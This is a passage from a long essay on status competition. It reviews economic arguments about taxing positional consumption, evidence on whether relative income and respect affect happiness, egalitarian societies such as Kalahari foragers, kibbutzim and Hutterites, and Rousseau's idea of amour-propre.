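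Taxing all spending removes the need to list which goods are bought for status, but it also discourages purchases that people value for other reasons. Effort in a pure contest for rank has no use except to win, whereas a family may want a larger kitchen because they love cooking. A tax that stops them from building it destroys something of value. McClure and Lee, in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax* (2024), add that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities over time. If rich buyers pay for the early versions of things that everyone will later use, a tax that discourages their spending also harms later buyers.

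*Assume the Positional* (Kashdan and Klein 2006) questions whether Frank would tax the right things. His case requires leisure and government activity to be much less positional than the private spending he wants to discourage. Yet people also compete over holidays, and officials compete for rank. The economist Robin Hanson complained in a blog post that Frank's book *Luxury Fever* offered no evidence on this point. Later that day, in *Mea Culpa*, he reported that he had found some. In a Swedish sample, for instance, income and cars were highly positional, while leisure and car safety were not. Hanson then asked, in *Against Makeup?*, whether supporters of such taxes would apply the results consistently or cite only those that suited their politics.

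Obst found some of the strongest effects of comparison when the extra income was for clothes and food, which look like natural candidates for a status tax, but also when it was for education. Parents who pay for tutoring may want their child to get ahead of other children, but the child also learns mathematics. In an exchange with the economist David Friedman, Frank himself placed health and safety among the least positional things people want, yet a tax on total spending would fall on private medicine as well as jewellery. The tax is easiest to defend for the biggest spenders, whose extra spending probably adds the least comfort and the most display.

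Kashdan and Klein also accuse Frank of ignoring how governments behave. For example, if ten lobbies competed for the 45 units of tax revenue on the same terms as the original rivals, they would use up 40.5 units competing. The tax therefore achieves its full apparent saving only if the government can spend the revenue without starting another contest.

Some writers suggest that people can often restrain themselves. An article on the Mises Wire, a libertarian site, gives the example of spectators at a football match, who notice after a few plays that standing up doesn't help and get into the habit of staying seated. That seems right for a crowd whose members can see and scold each other, but less promising for a whole housing market. Grolleau, Marciano and Mzoughi (2018), in *How status seeking may prevent Coasean bargaining*, argue that rivals for status may fail to strike a mutually profitable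 deal even when bargaining costs nothing. This makes sense, since a deal that enriches both rivals can still leave one of them lower in rank. In the evolutionary model of *Social Rewards, Externalities and Stable Preferences*, prestige can lead people to do more of what helps others but not less of what harms them. If that holds outside the model, social approval could encourage people to endow hospitals but wouldn't stop them from building bigger houses.

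### One tier or many?

Instead of taxing spending, a society could change how finely it ranks people. Schools choose between letter grades and pass or fail, and airlines choose how many boarding groups to have. In *Allocating Positional Goods*, Xiao (2025) worked out when adding tiers helps or hurts the people who compete for them.

In Xiao's model, a seller charges people for places in tiers. A person's status is the share of people in lower tiers plus half the share in the same tier. If everyone takes part, average status is therefore one half however many tiers there are, but tiers can change who gets the status and what they pay. People differ in how much they value status, and the seller can't observe this directly. To put the people who value it most at the top, the seller has to charge enough for the upper tiers to keep the others out.

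Suppose the values people place on status are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a single free tier, everyone has a status of one half, and the average benefit is 0.25. Suppose instead that people are split into two equal tiers and the upper one costs 0.25, the price that makes the person in the middle indifferent between them. The average benefit after payment falls to about 0.19. With a separate tier for every valuation, it falls to about 0.17. The people who value status most get the most of it, but they pay so much that buyers as a whole are worse off than with a single free tier.

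The result reverses when most people care little about status and a few care enormously. If the share of people who value status at more than t is 1/(1 + t)², the average valuation is 1, a single free tier gives an average benefit of 0.5, and unlimited tiers give about 0.67. In general, Xiao shows that more tiers lower buyers' welfare when the distribution of valuations has a thin tail and raise it when the tail is heavy, provided the same people take part. (The tail is thin when the failure rate increases, meaning that as t rises, a growing fraction of those who value status at t or more value it at barely more than t.) These results are averages, and even in the heavy-tailed case, people who care only a little about status would do better with one tier.

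Much also depends on whether people compete with money or effort. When they pay money, the seller receives what the buyers lose, and if the seller had to share it out among them, the finest ranking would be best for buyers as a group in both cases. When they compete through effort, as students do, there is no money to share out. Xiao concludes that admission by lottery would serve students better than selection if their abilities have a thin tail, but that selection would serve them better on average if a few are exceptionally able. If schooling is productive enough, selection can be best for society however much it harms students. Tarko is more optimistic about markets, claiming in *Polycentric status contests* (2026) that they tend to break up the worst status hierarchies into competing ones.

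### Motives or effects

People often object to the motives behind rivalry rather than the effects discussed so far. They think it's petty to want a bigger house than the neighbours. Landes (2013), in *Positional Concerns and Institutions*, explains why this is a poor basis for policy. Even if envy is always a vice, governments don't punish every vice, and most of us wouldn't want them to pursue every liar. Envy can also be a response to unfairness, as when the boss's son gets the promotion, and blaming the envious person then protects the unfairness. Landes thinks inefficiency and the effect of competition on how equally people live are better reasons for regulation.

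The philosopher Rutger Claassen's *The status struggle* (2008) raises the more practical difficulty that we can't reliably separate status motives from others. Someone who buys a heavy new car may want safety, comfort and the respect of colleagues, and may not know in what proportions. Claassen also rejects judging by effects, because we have no settled way to decide which effects count and how much. For example, we would have to decide whether a neighbour's wounded pride counts as a harm, and whether the pleasure of a passer-by who admires the car counts as a benefit. In life, somebody has to estimate b, which was given in the contest.

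Claassen instead asks how positional competition affects recognition. Drawing on the philosopher Axel Honneth, he treats the competition as a struggle for recognition of one's achievements, and holds that people need this recognition to run their own lives. He thinks this gives a better answer to liberals who see any interference with competition as an attack on freedom. An example Frank takes from Adam Smith shows the idea's appeal. In Smith's Britain, a day labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. A labourer who bought one wasn't trying to outrank anybody. Frank also retells a newspaper report about a thirteen-year-old from a trailer park in Illinois whose classmates mocked her clothes and ordered her out of her seat on the school bus. As standards of dress rose, people had to spend more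 on clothes to be treated with ordinary respect.

Claassen's approach helps identify the harms that matter most, and being shut out is worse than coming second. But we still have to measure effects. A school that introduces uniforms to protect a child who is mocked for her clothes has to find out whether the other children stop mocking her or start mocking her shoes and phone instead.

The economic case against contests for rank is strong when many similar people spend heavily, the effort produces little for anyone else, and cheaper rules would give the same result. But it doesn't settle whether rank is worth having. In the contest model, the economist assumes the value of the prize, V, so the ten rivals use up 90 units whether the prize is a surgeon's post or an empty title. Frank's tax also preserves rank. The richest family still has the largest house on the street, which is part of the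 reason the tax hurts them so little.

Ending the waste from competition for rank wouldn't necessarily end the unhappiness it causes. In *A pure hedonic theory of utility and status*, Courty and Engineer (2019) consider people who compare how well off they feel instead of what they own. Such people have no special reason to overspend on cars, since a holiday that made them equally happy would do as much for their standing. A society of these people might waste nothing on rivalry, but its members could still be miserable because their neighbours were happier.

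## Does standing above others make people happier?

In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds, a question similar to Frank's about houses and holidays. In the first world, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both, so you could buy twice as much in the second. About half chose the first world, where they would be poorer but earn more than other people.

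They cared most about ranking above others in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor. They cared least about it for holidays, where most people preferred more time off even if others had more still. One explanation is that people want position partly for what it brings. Being better-looking than others helps in finding a partner, and getting more praise than colleagues helps in winning promotion, but two weeks off are just as restful if other people get a month.

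These answers show what people think they would choose, and people can be wrong about what will make them happy. For example, someone who buys a small house in a wealthy neighbourhood to impress old friends might not foresee soon comparing it with the new neighbours' larger houses. To find out whether standing above others makes people happier, researchers have to measure how happy they are.

### Richer neighbours

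*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2004) compared people's happiness with the earnings of those around them, using two rounds of an American household survey from the late 1980s and early 1990s. The main analysis covered 8,944 observations of people who were married or living with a partner and who rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Luttmer counted everyone in the same census district as neighbours. These districts had about 150,000 inhabitants on average.

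Among people with the same income and similar circumstances, those living where local earnings were twice as high scored about 0.14 points lower on happiness. Doubling a household's own income went with a gain of only 0.08 points, but this figure is probably too low, because people misreport their incomes and the calculation had already accounted for the value of their homes. After Luttmer corrected for both problems, doubling one's own income went with a gain of 0.25 points, and doubling the neighbours' earnings went with a loss of 0.19.

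People in rich districts could be less happy for reasons other than comparison, perhaps because cheerful people tend to settle in poorer places. Luttmer therefore followed the same people from one survey round to the next, and got an estimate of about the same size but much less certain. The most convincing test would use only people who stayed in the same district while its earnings changed, but the margin of error for that test was too wide to support a conclusion.

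Residents of rich districts worried more about paying their bills and argued more with their partners about money, which suggests real strain and not only a higher standard for calling themselves happy. However, Luttmer found no clear effect on health and little on depression. The effect of neighbours' earnings was stronger for people who often socialised with their neighbours, but not for people who often saw friends from elsewhere, as we would expect if people compare themselves with those they meet.

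However, richer neighbours can also be good to have. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) uses American survey data from Gallup and finds that people report higher well-being where their own ZIP code is richer, but lower well-being where the wider region is richer. Other people's income can provoke envy and raise local prices, but it can also pay for better parks and schools, give people hope of earning more themselves, or make them happy for their neighbours. Luttmer's districts are much larger than most ZIP codes, so both findings may be correct. But we would expect envy to be strongest among close neighbours, so if they do feel it, something else must outweigh it.

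The evidence from low-income countries is also mixed. Some researchers have found that poor people there are happier when others around them earn more, and attribute this to close community ties. Lotteries offer a better test of cause, because chance decides whose neighbour gets rich. Kuhn and colleagues found in 2011 that people didn't become less happy when their neighbours won. But a lottery win is an unusual kind of success because it doesn't depend on talent or effort, so neighbours have little reason to feel outdone.

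### Rank or income?

Luttmer measured the average income of people's neighbours. Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, proposed that people care instead about how many others earn more than they do. They used 86,679 observations of about 12,000 British adults, collected between 1997 and 2004. They defined a person's rank as the share of others who earned less, from 0 for the lowest earner to 1 for the highest.

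After the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, education and employment, the highest earner was 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied with life than the lowest. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a gain of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. When the researchers included both rank and income in the analysis, rank still predicted satisfaction but income didn't. The result was similar when they ranked people only against others in the same region, of the same age, or of the same sex and level of education.

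The result is less decisive than it sounds because rank and income rise together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. In separate calculations, rank explained 8.38% of the variation in satisfaction and income explained 8.26%. When Boyce and colleagues followed the same people over time, the difference in satisfaction between the bottom and top ranks shrank from 0.29 standard deviations to 0.06. Much of the original difference therefore probably reflects lasting traits, such as cheerfulness, that help people earn more and also make them more satisfied. Errors in reported income would shrink the estimate too, so the true effect may be somewhat larger than 0.06.

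### Can everyone become happier at once?

If happiness depended only on rank, economic growth could not make people happier on the whole, because it can't raise everyone's rank. Boyce and colleagues suggest that this may explain a puzzle the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. Richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but countries didn't seem to become happier as they grew richer.

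A simple equation shows what is at issue. Suppose a person's happiness depends on their own income, y, and on the average income of the people they compare themselves with, m:

happiness = a ln y − b ln m.

If everyone's income doubles, happiness changes by (a − b) ln 2, where a measures how much a household's own income raises its happiness and b measures how much its neighbours' income lowers it. If a and b are equal, the two effects cancel and happiness doesn't change. Luttmer's corrected estimates were 0.365 for a and 0.279 for b, so doubling all incomes would raise happiness by about 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. That is about a quarter of what one household would gain if only its own income doubled, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no gain at all.

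People in rich countries report more satisfaction with their lives than people in poor ones. This is hard to explain if people's happiness depends only on their rank within their own country, because every country has people at the top and the bottom. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers concluded in 2008 that absolute income matters more than relative income. Someone who accepts Easterlin's view can reply that rich countries also tend to have better hospitals and more honest governments, and that the real test is whether a country becomes happier over decades of growth. But growth pays for things like better hospitals, so even if this reply is right, wealth can make a whole population happier if it is spent on the right things.

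Even if a country's happiness stayed flat while it grew richer, this wouldn't prove that its people were comparing themselves with one another. They might have got used to higher incomes, in effect comparing themselves with their own past. Growth would then fail to make them happier, but rivalry wouldn't be the reason.

### Finding out what others earn

Surveys can't entirely rule out that something else makes high earners more content. An experiment at the University of California avoided this problem by changing what people knew about their colleagues' pay without changing anybody's pay. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of California's state employees on a searchable website. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of employees on three campuses about the site, then surveyed all the employees several days later. The email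 raised the share who had used the site from 19% to nearly 50%. Most of the new users looked up people in their own department.

The main analysis covered 6,411 employees. The email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by about a tenth of a standard deviation among those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job. It also raised the share of them who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. Employees who earned more than the median became no more satisfied and no less likely to look for a new job. The negative effects were concentrated among the lowest-paid quarter of each department.

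These figures are averages for everyone who received the email, including people who ignored it or already knew about the site. If the email affected only the people it led to visit the site, satisfaction among low earners in that group fell about 3.6 times as much, or by over a third of a standard deviation.

The email went to employees chosen at random, so it must have caused the difference, provided that the recipients and non-recipients who answered the survey were comparable. Only about a fifth of employees answered, and those who had received the email were slightly less likely to. But a dummy email about the pay of top administrators lowered the response rate just as much, so the content of the salary site probably didn't determine who answered.

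The experiment doesn't show why low earners minded. They may have disliked ranking low, or concluded that the university was treating them unfairly. The satisfaction measure included a question about whether pay was fair. Someone can be angry at earning less than a colleague for the same work without wanting to earn more than the colleague. The result does count against the idea that people mainly take a colleague's high salary as good news about their own prospects, since low earners would then have been pleased.

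*The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) studied a similar change across a whole country. In 2001, Norway's tax records became easy to search online, so people could look up the incomes of their friends and neighbours. According to surveys from 1985 to 2013, this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Other things also changed in Norway around 2001, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Perez-Truglia therefore also made other comparisons, such as between people with better and worse internet access.

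The Norwegian evidence separates money from rank in a way that ordinary surveys can't. Putting tax records online widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people without letting the rich buy anything new, so the increase can't have come from what their money bought. It could have come from what people learned about their own position or from what others learned about them. A badly paid Norwegian might already have known their pay was low and still have minded that an old classmate could now look it up. The gap could have widened because poorer people became less happy, because richer people became happier, or both.

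Both cases suggest that a society can change how much rank hurts people by changing how visible it is. But when pay is secret, employees can't find out whether their employer is underpaying them.

### Falling behind and getting ahead

In the Californian experiment, low earners lost satisfaction and high earners gained none. If people generally mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, comparing themselves with one another makes them less happy on the whole. Boyce and colleagues found signs of this in the British data, which fitted best when each person who earned more counted 1.75 times as much as each person who earned less. Their formula simplifies to

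felt rank = B/(B + 1.75A),

where B is the number of people below and A is the number above. Without the extra weight, five people in order of income would have ranks of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With it, they have felt ranks of 0, 0.16, 0.36, 0.63 and 1, and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.43.

On this formula, when one person overtakes another, one gains as much as the other loses. If the people with felt ranks of 0.36 and 0.63 change places, one gains 0.27 and the other loses 0.27. The total stays the same however often people swap, so a society would gain nothing by preventing people from overtaking one another. It might gain if people compared themselves less, but only if those who make no comparisons feel better than the average person who does. A fall may hurt more than an equal rise pleases, but the formula can't capture that because it includes only people's current ranks.

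Some of the evidence doesn't fit the asymmetry. In Luttmer's data, having richer neighbours was linked to lower happiness about equally among people who earned more than the local average and people who earned less. When Card and colleagues compared professors with the whole campus instead of their own department, those above the median became more satisfied after learning what others earned. Across all employees, the email's average effect on satisfaction was slightly negative but too small to distinguish from zero. The asymmetry is reasonably well supported for pay within a department, but it may not hold for every kind of comparison.

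### Being above others or being respected

Income is only one basis for standing, and other people's respect may matter more for happiness. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) compares the effects of wealth with those of being respected and admired in face-to-face groups, such as colleagues or friends. It quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires.

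Researchers first studied 80 members of 12 American student groups, including sororities. The students rated how much each of the others was respected, admired and looked up to. The researchers combined these ratings with the students' views of their own standing and the number of leadership posts they had held. A student who was one standard deviation higher on this measure was about a third of a standard deviation higher in well-being, while family income made almost no difference. In another study, the same researchers followed 116 business students from just before graduation until nine months after it. Those who felt more respected in their new workplaces than they had among their classmates tended to become happier, and those who felt less respected tended to become less happy.

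These two studies can't show that respect makes people happy, because happy people may earn more respect, or may think they have more. Anderson and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 228 people. Some compared themselves with people who have no respect or influence in any of their groups, and others with people who have a great deal. The first group reported higher well-being, by roughly half a standard deviation. The same exercise with wealth, education and jobs made no difference. The researchers assigned the comparisons at random, so the comparison must have caused the difference in well-being. But they measured well-being straight afterwards, and nobody's standing had changed, so the result shows only that thinking about respect can briefly change how people feel.

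The experiment suggests that people enjoy having more respect than others, but a survey of 315 Americans in the same paper gives some reason to think that they mainly enjoy being accepted. Participants reported how much respect they had in their three most important groups, how much power they felt they had there, and how far others accepted, included and liked them. After the researchers adjusted for income, education and personality, the link between respect and well-being was 0.30. It fell to 0.15 when they also adjusted for power. When they adjusted for acceptance instead, it fell to 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

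Everyone in a group can be accepted, so if acceptance explains most of the benefit of respect, people could have that benefit without standing above anybody. The survey can't establish this, because the same people answered all the questions at the same time. Respect may lead to acceptance, acceptance may lead to respect, or general contentment may make people report more of both. The role of power is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to do without rank, because not everyone can have the most influence over what a group does.

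The questions about respect also mix esteem, which every member of a group could have ("Others admire me"), with status, which only some could have ("I have high social standing"). The analysis of the student groups compared each member with their own group's average, so it couldn't show whether a group would be happier if all its members respected one another more.

Other evidence suggests that people care less about surpassing others than about being seen to do so. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which people's answers implied that success nobody else knew about was worth at most 19.3% as much to them as success others could see. On average, they would accept a grade one point lower if other people believed it was one point higher. They still wanted to look better than their peers, so they were hardly seeking equal respect.

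Having respect may also be better for people than pursuing it. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who highly valued power, wealth and prominence had lower well-being than those who didn't. The pursuit may make people unhappy, or unhappy people may be more inclined to think that prominence would help.

To find out whether people need rank or only respect, researchers would have to compare whole groups. For example, they could compare a choir whose members admire only the soloists with one whose members also value the people who sing the inner parts well. If the weakest singers in the second choir are about as happy as its soloists, respect is probably enough. If they feel valued but are still much less happy, being outranked must hurt in itself.

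## Has any society managed without rivalry for status?

If people everywhere compete for status and cannot stop, every future with people in it will contain rivalry, whether or not a good future needs it. Most known societies have ranks, but to show that rivalry is unavoidable, we would also need evidence that people of every kind want status and that communities failed to suppress status-seeking even when they tried hard.

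### Does everyone want it?

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) looked for the first kind of evidence in several hundred studies. They define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, so they cover prestige and leave out research on dominance. They call a motive fundamental if it meets four criteria. Satisfying it must affect people's long-term well-being and health as well as their mood. It must drive many kinds of behaviour in many settings. People must want its object for its own sake, whereas a child wants ice cream because of a more basic hunger. People must also have the motive whatever their culture, sex, age or personality.

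They conclude that the desire for status passes all four tests. It passes the second test most easily, because people work to gain status and react strongly when they might lose it. Across 208 experiments on stress, tasks in which others might judge people's performance, such as mental arithmetic in front of an audience, raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks without the risk of being judged. In Detroit, threats to status were the most common trigger of killings between men, and many of the quarrels began over something as small as whose turn it was at a pool table.

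The third test is harder, since people might seek status only to be liked and accepted. The reviewers cite several studies in which status or respect predicted well-being even after researchers adjusted for acceptance. People's behaviour also suggests that they want status for other reasons. For example, people who care more about status ask for help less often, even though asking tends to make others like them.

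The largest study of whether people everywhere want status covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that those who felt respected were happier in every region. But it measured whether people felt that others treated them with respect and whether they were proud of something. Everyone in a country could say yes to both, so a universal wish for this kind of respect would not make rivalry unavoidable.

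Fewer studies have tested whether people want to outrank others. In one laboratory study, 88% of participants wanted the first or second rank in their group. In another study, 55% of participants wanted to be at or near the top of their real workplaces, teams and clubs. Some people who choose a lower rank may do so because they think the group expects it. In a separate experiment with 226 people, participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had equal status. The wish to be above others is therefore common, but the evidence that it is universal is much weaker than the evidence for a wish to be respected. Its strength also varies. In a five-country experiment, participants in every country gave up money to win applause, but the amount differed by country.

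### The worthless ox

Even if everyone wants status, people might not compete for it openly if others punish those who do. The anthropologist Richard Lee learned how this works from the Ju/'hoansi, foragers of the Kalahari Desert whom outsiders then called the !Kung. *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (Lee, 1969) describes how he bought a 1,200-pound ox to thank them for a year's help, enough to give each of 150 guests at least four pounds of meat. For days, visitors kept telling him that the animal was a bag of bones and that the feast would end in hunger or a fight. When the butchers cut into its chest on Christmas morning, they found about two inches of fat, and everyone but Lee burst out laughing.

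Lee then discovered that they treated their own hunters the same way. A man who has killed a large animal is supposed to sit quietly and, when asked, say he saw hardly anything. The people who go to carry the meat home complain about being dragged so far for such a wretched carcass, and the hunter is supposed to agree. Tomazo, a respected hunter, explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to see himself as a chief and other people as his servants, and that his pride will one day lead him to kill somebody. They insult his meat to "cool his heart and make him gentle".

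In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm found similar practices among foragers on several continents. He calls the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy", a term from his article *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993). In such a hierarchy, the rest of the group combines to control the few strong individuals who would otherwise control it. Boehm thinks humans tend by nature both to dominate and to resent being dominated, and that foragers stay equal because they act on their resentment together.

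Egalitarian foraging bands usually respond first with gossip and ridicule when someone tries to put himself above the others. When a man among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they let him see that they found it funny. The G/wi of the Kalahari pretend not to hear someone who has offended them, or deliberately misunderstand him. Bands may also ignore a leader's orders, move away from him in the night or expel him, and the Netsilik of the Arctic once executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them. Some rules prevent such trouble. Among the Ju/'hoansi, the owner of the first arrow to hit an animal distributes the meat. Men often swap arrows, so the owner may not have been on the hunt.

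Boehm reads this constant effort as a sign that the wish to dominate never goes away. That seems right for some people, but a band of thirty would need to be vigilant even if only one or two of its members wanted to rule it. His examples can't show how common such people are, or how often bands fail to stop them, because he searched for informative reports instead of drawing a representative sample. Many of the reports are only a line or two long.

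The equality Boehm describes is also mainly among men. When a visiting scientist asked the Ona of Tierra del Fuego about their chiefs, a man named Kankoat replied that the men were all captains and "all the women are sailors". Equality did not bring peace either. Foragers kill one another at a high rate for the size of their groups, and men often do so in conflicts over women.

### What a good hunter still gets

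Foragers mock a good hunter's kill, but they know who the good hunters are and, Boehm reports, respect them. That respect may bring advantages. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies to find out whether men of higher status had more wives, more children or children more likely to survive. It expressed the link as a correlation, where 0 means no link and higher numbers mean a closer one.

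The overall figure was 0.19, so status accounted for less than 4% of the differences in men's reproductive success. The figure for foragers was 0.18, when it should have been close to zero if levelling had made status useless. It was almost the same for gardeners (0.17) and for people who farm with ploughs and draught animals (0.18). Herders had a higher figure, 0.29, but it rested on only 15 results and was not reliably different from the others. Among other primates, the corresponding figure for male rank and mating success was 0.80. Human societies, including those with chiefs and landlords, therefore seem to weaken the link considerably without eliminating it, though the primate figure measures only mating, not surviving young.

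Most of these studies measured things that tend to bring status, such as strength, hunting skill and wealth, rather than status itself. A strong, healthy man might have more children whatever his neighbours think of him. *Polygyny without wealth* measured status more directly, using men's popularity in a gift-giving game among the BaYaka of Central Africa, who accumulate no material wealth. Men who were popular in the game were more likely to have several wives, and men with several wives had more living children for their age. Differences in physical quality didn't explain which men had several wives.

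Strict levelling may reduce such advantages further. According to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*, neither foraging success nor willingness to share predicted well how many children people had among the Batek of Malaysia. Hadza men with better reputations as hunters have younger wives, but their reputations don't predict how stressed they are. The paper reports that Hadza women's reputations as foragers don't predict their stress either. But it also says the women differ so little in property and leadership that the researchers struggled to find any difference in status to measure, which would make an effect hard to detect.

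The desire for status could have evolved even through a link as weak as 0.19, because a small advantage adds up over many generations. This explains why people might have the desire, but it doesn't show that they must act on it or that acting on it benefits them.

### Equality on purpose

Foragers have little property to fight over and can walk away from a bully. The kibbutzim, Israeli communes, tried to achieve equality in a modern economy. The first was founded in 1910, and by 1990 they had about 125,000 members. Members owned property jointly, received equal shares of the income whatever their work, and ate in a common dining hall. They rotated the leadership posts so that no one could build up power, and at first they refused to hire outside workers because they regarded doing so as exploitation.

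Differences in standing appeared in the kibbutzim anyway. The sociologist Eva Rosenfeld, whose work opened a debate on the subject in 1951, described a special kind of stratification in which some members had better access to the community's resources than others. She did not think this made them a separate class, and researchers agreed for decades afterwards. *Worker equality and adult development* (Snarey and Lydens, 1990) gives some reason to think the differences mattered less than elsewhere. Among city workers in Israel and North America, people of higher social standing scored higher on measures of moral development and personal maturity, but among kibbutz workers the scores were not significantly related to education, occupation or class.

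Equal pay created a different problem, because people with valuable skills could earn more by leaving and people without them had a good reason to join. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, and that members of wealthier kibbutzim were more inclined to stay. Leaving a wealthy kibbutz meant giving up more, because members couldn't take a share of the common property with them. A debt crisis in the 1980s made many kibbutzim poorer just as a growing technology industry offered skilled people higher pay outside. The share of members in one of the main kibbutz movements who favoured material rewards for people who held office rose from 25% in 1989 to 51% in 1996. In 2004, only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared income equally, while most let members keep part of what they earned.

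An engineer who leaves a kibbutz for a better salary may want a bigger flat or a safer retirement without caring whether anyone else has them, so such departures don't show that the desire for status won out. The kibbutzim also kept equal pay for most of a century, and for many years their living standards were above the Israeli average. But their history does show that equality among members could depend on inequality with outsiders. Between 1990 and 1995, hired workers rose from 31% to 52% of the workforce in kibbutz industry. In one kibbutz that a researcher studied closely, the members mostly managed the factory and the hired workers did the manual jobs.

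The Hutterites, a Christian group that lives mainly on the North American prairies, have lasted longer. They adopted common ownership in the sixteenth century and, with interruptions, have practised it since. Their colonies usually divide before they reach about 150 people. Members dress alike and own almost nothing individually. When a colony needs a new preacher, the men nominate candidates and choose one by lot, so an ambitious man can't secure the post by campaigning, though he still needs enough esteem to be nominated. Boehm sees a close parallel between foragers and the Mennonites, a group related to the Hutterites, who also take great care to stop anyone from gaining personal authority.

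The Hutterites manage this partly by making it harder to leave for the outside world. Kibbutz children met other Israelis in the army at 18 and knew what they could earn elsewhere. A Hutterite who leaves traditionally gets no share of the colony's wealth, and often has little formal schooling and few friends outside. Women traditionally have no vote in colony matters.

Foragers, kibbutz members and Hutterites all suppressed large differences in wealth and in the power to give orders, at least among the people they counted as equals. The foragers and Hutterites also suppressed showing off. None of them stopped people from thinking more highly of some neighbours than of others, and they had no need to, since a band eats better when it knows who hunts well. Cheng (2020) proposes that humans evolved to resist coercive dominance but to accept prestige, because followers benefit from it too. The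 Ju/'hoansi fit this only partly, because they insult a good hunter before he has coerced anybody.

Keeping people equal burdened different people in each society. Ju/'hoansi hunters had to belittle their own best work, and anyone who stood out in a small band risked mockery or worse from the only people they knew. A talented kibbutz member had to choose between their community and the full reward for their skill. Among the Hutterites, the burden is heaviest for people who would have preferred another life. These are serious burdens, but many people under a chief or a landlord have borne heavier ones and had less equality.

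### Could people stop wanting it?

Even if everyone wants status today, their descendants might not. Hunger is as universal as any motive, but drugs such as semaglutide now weaken it in millions of people. No known treatment weakens the desire for status, but some people have a much stronger desire than others, and whatever causes the difference might provide a way to change it. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland are confident that culture plays a part, but leave the roles of testosterone, genes and early experience to future research.

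Changing one hormone might only redirect the desire for status. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that in many societies men's testosterone falls when they become fathers. They suggest that fathers may still seek status, but more by building social networks and less by trying to attract partners.

The kibbutz was a longer test of upbringing. Its founders hoped to create a new kind of person who cared more about the group than about themselves. Children lived in communal houses apart from their parents and had a socialist education. Many of the members who later accepted unequal pay had grown up this way. They had also grown up beside a capitalist society, so it was not a clean test, but it gives little support to the confidence of Skinner's character Frazier that training can remove envy.

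Giving people more status is unlikely to stop them from wanting it. In one experiment, participants told to play a highly respected negotiator cared more than other participants about whether their opponent showed them respect.

If someone found a way to weaken the desire for status, the result would depend on which part of it they weakened. People who want esteem often earn it by being useful. In another experiment, participants who learned that their group thought highly of them gave more to the common fund in the next round, and those who learned that it thought only moderately of them gave less. A community without the desire for esteem would need other reasons for people to contribute, like those that parents and anonymous donors already have.

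If the Ju/'hoansi lost all desire for esteem, they would also lose their gentlest means of control. The joke about the ox worked on Lee because he wanted people to think well of his gift, and insulting a hunter's meat curbs his pride for the same reason. A hunter or a bully who didn't care what the neighbours thought would shrug off the insult, and the group would have to rely more on expulsion and force.

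The wish to dominate seems much easier to do without. But if Boehm is right, people resist bullies partly by acting together on that same wish, so a population treated to remove it might submit to the first person who had escaped treatment. Removing the wish safely would require leaving people's dislike of being dominated intact, and nobody yet knows whether the two can be separated.

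## Is the wish to be recognised as better part of a full human life?

Suppose a treatment could remove people's wish to stand above others but leave them able to resist a bully. Some philosophers would regret its use because they think people who lost this wish would lose part of a full human life, however content they became. The best-known recent version of this view comes from the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who drew on Hegel and Nietzsche in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). The idea that people's sense of themselves depends partly on how others see them is older, and its most influential source is a writer who deplored most of the effects of this dependence.

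### Wanting to be looked at

In his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished two kinds of self-love. *Amour de soi* is the concern for survival and comfort that humans share with other animals. *Amour-propre* is concern for how one compares with others and how one looks to them, so a person living alone can satisfy only *amour de soi*.

Rousseau imagined that *amour-propre* began when people who had started to live near one another gathered around a large tree to sing and dance. Each began to look at the others and to want their attention in return. The best singers and dancers, the handsomest and the strongest were the most highly regarded, and Rousseau called this the first step towards inequality and vice. By his own time, he thought, the rich valued what they had only because others lacked it. Yet he traced people's best achievements to the same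 craving for distinction, along with a far larger number of bad things.

Rousseau also thought the craving was connected to love. In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, he says that anyone who wants to be loved wants to be preferred, and so must seem more lovable than others to at least one person.

In *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* (2008), the philosopher Frederick Neuhouser argues that Rousseau condemned only an inflamed form of *amour-propre*. The passion always concerns a person's standing relative to others, but being their equal is also a relative standing, so someone can care intensely about how others see them and want only to count for as much as everyone else. Neuhouser also thinks the passion is indispensable, because caring what others think teaches people to look at themselves from outside, which they must be able to do to reason together about what is good for all of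 them. If he is right, people need *amour-propre* for a full life but might miss nothing by having no wish for superiority.

### The master's disappointing victory

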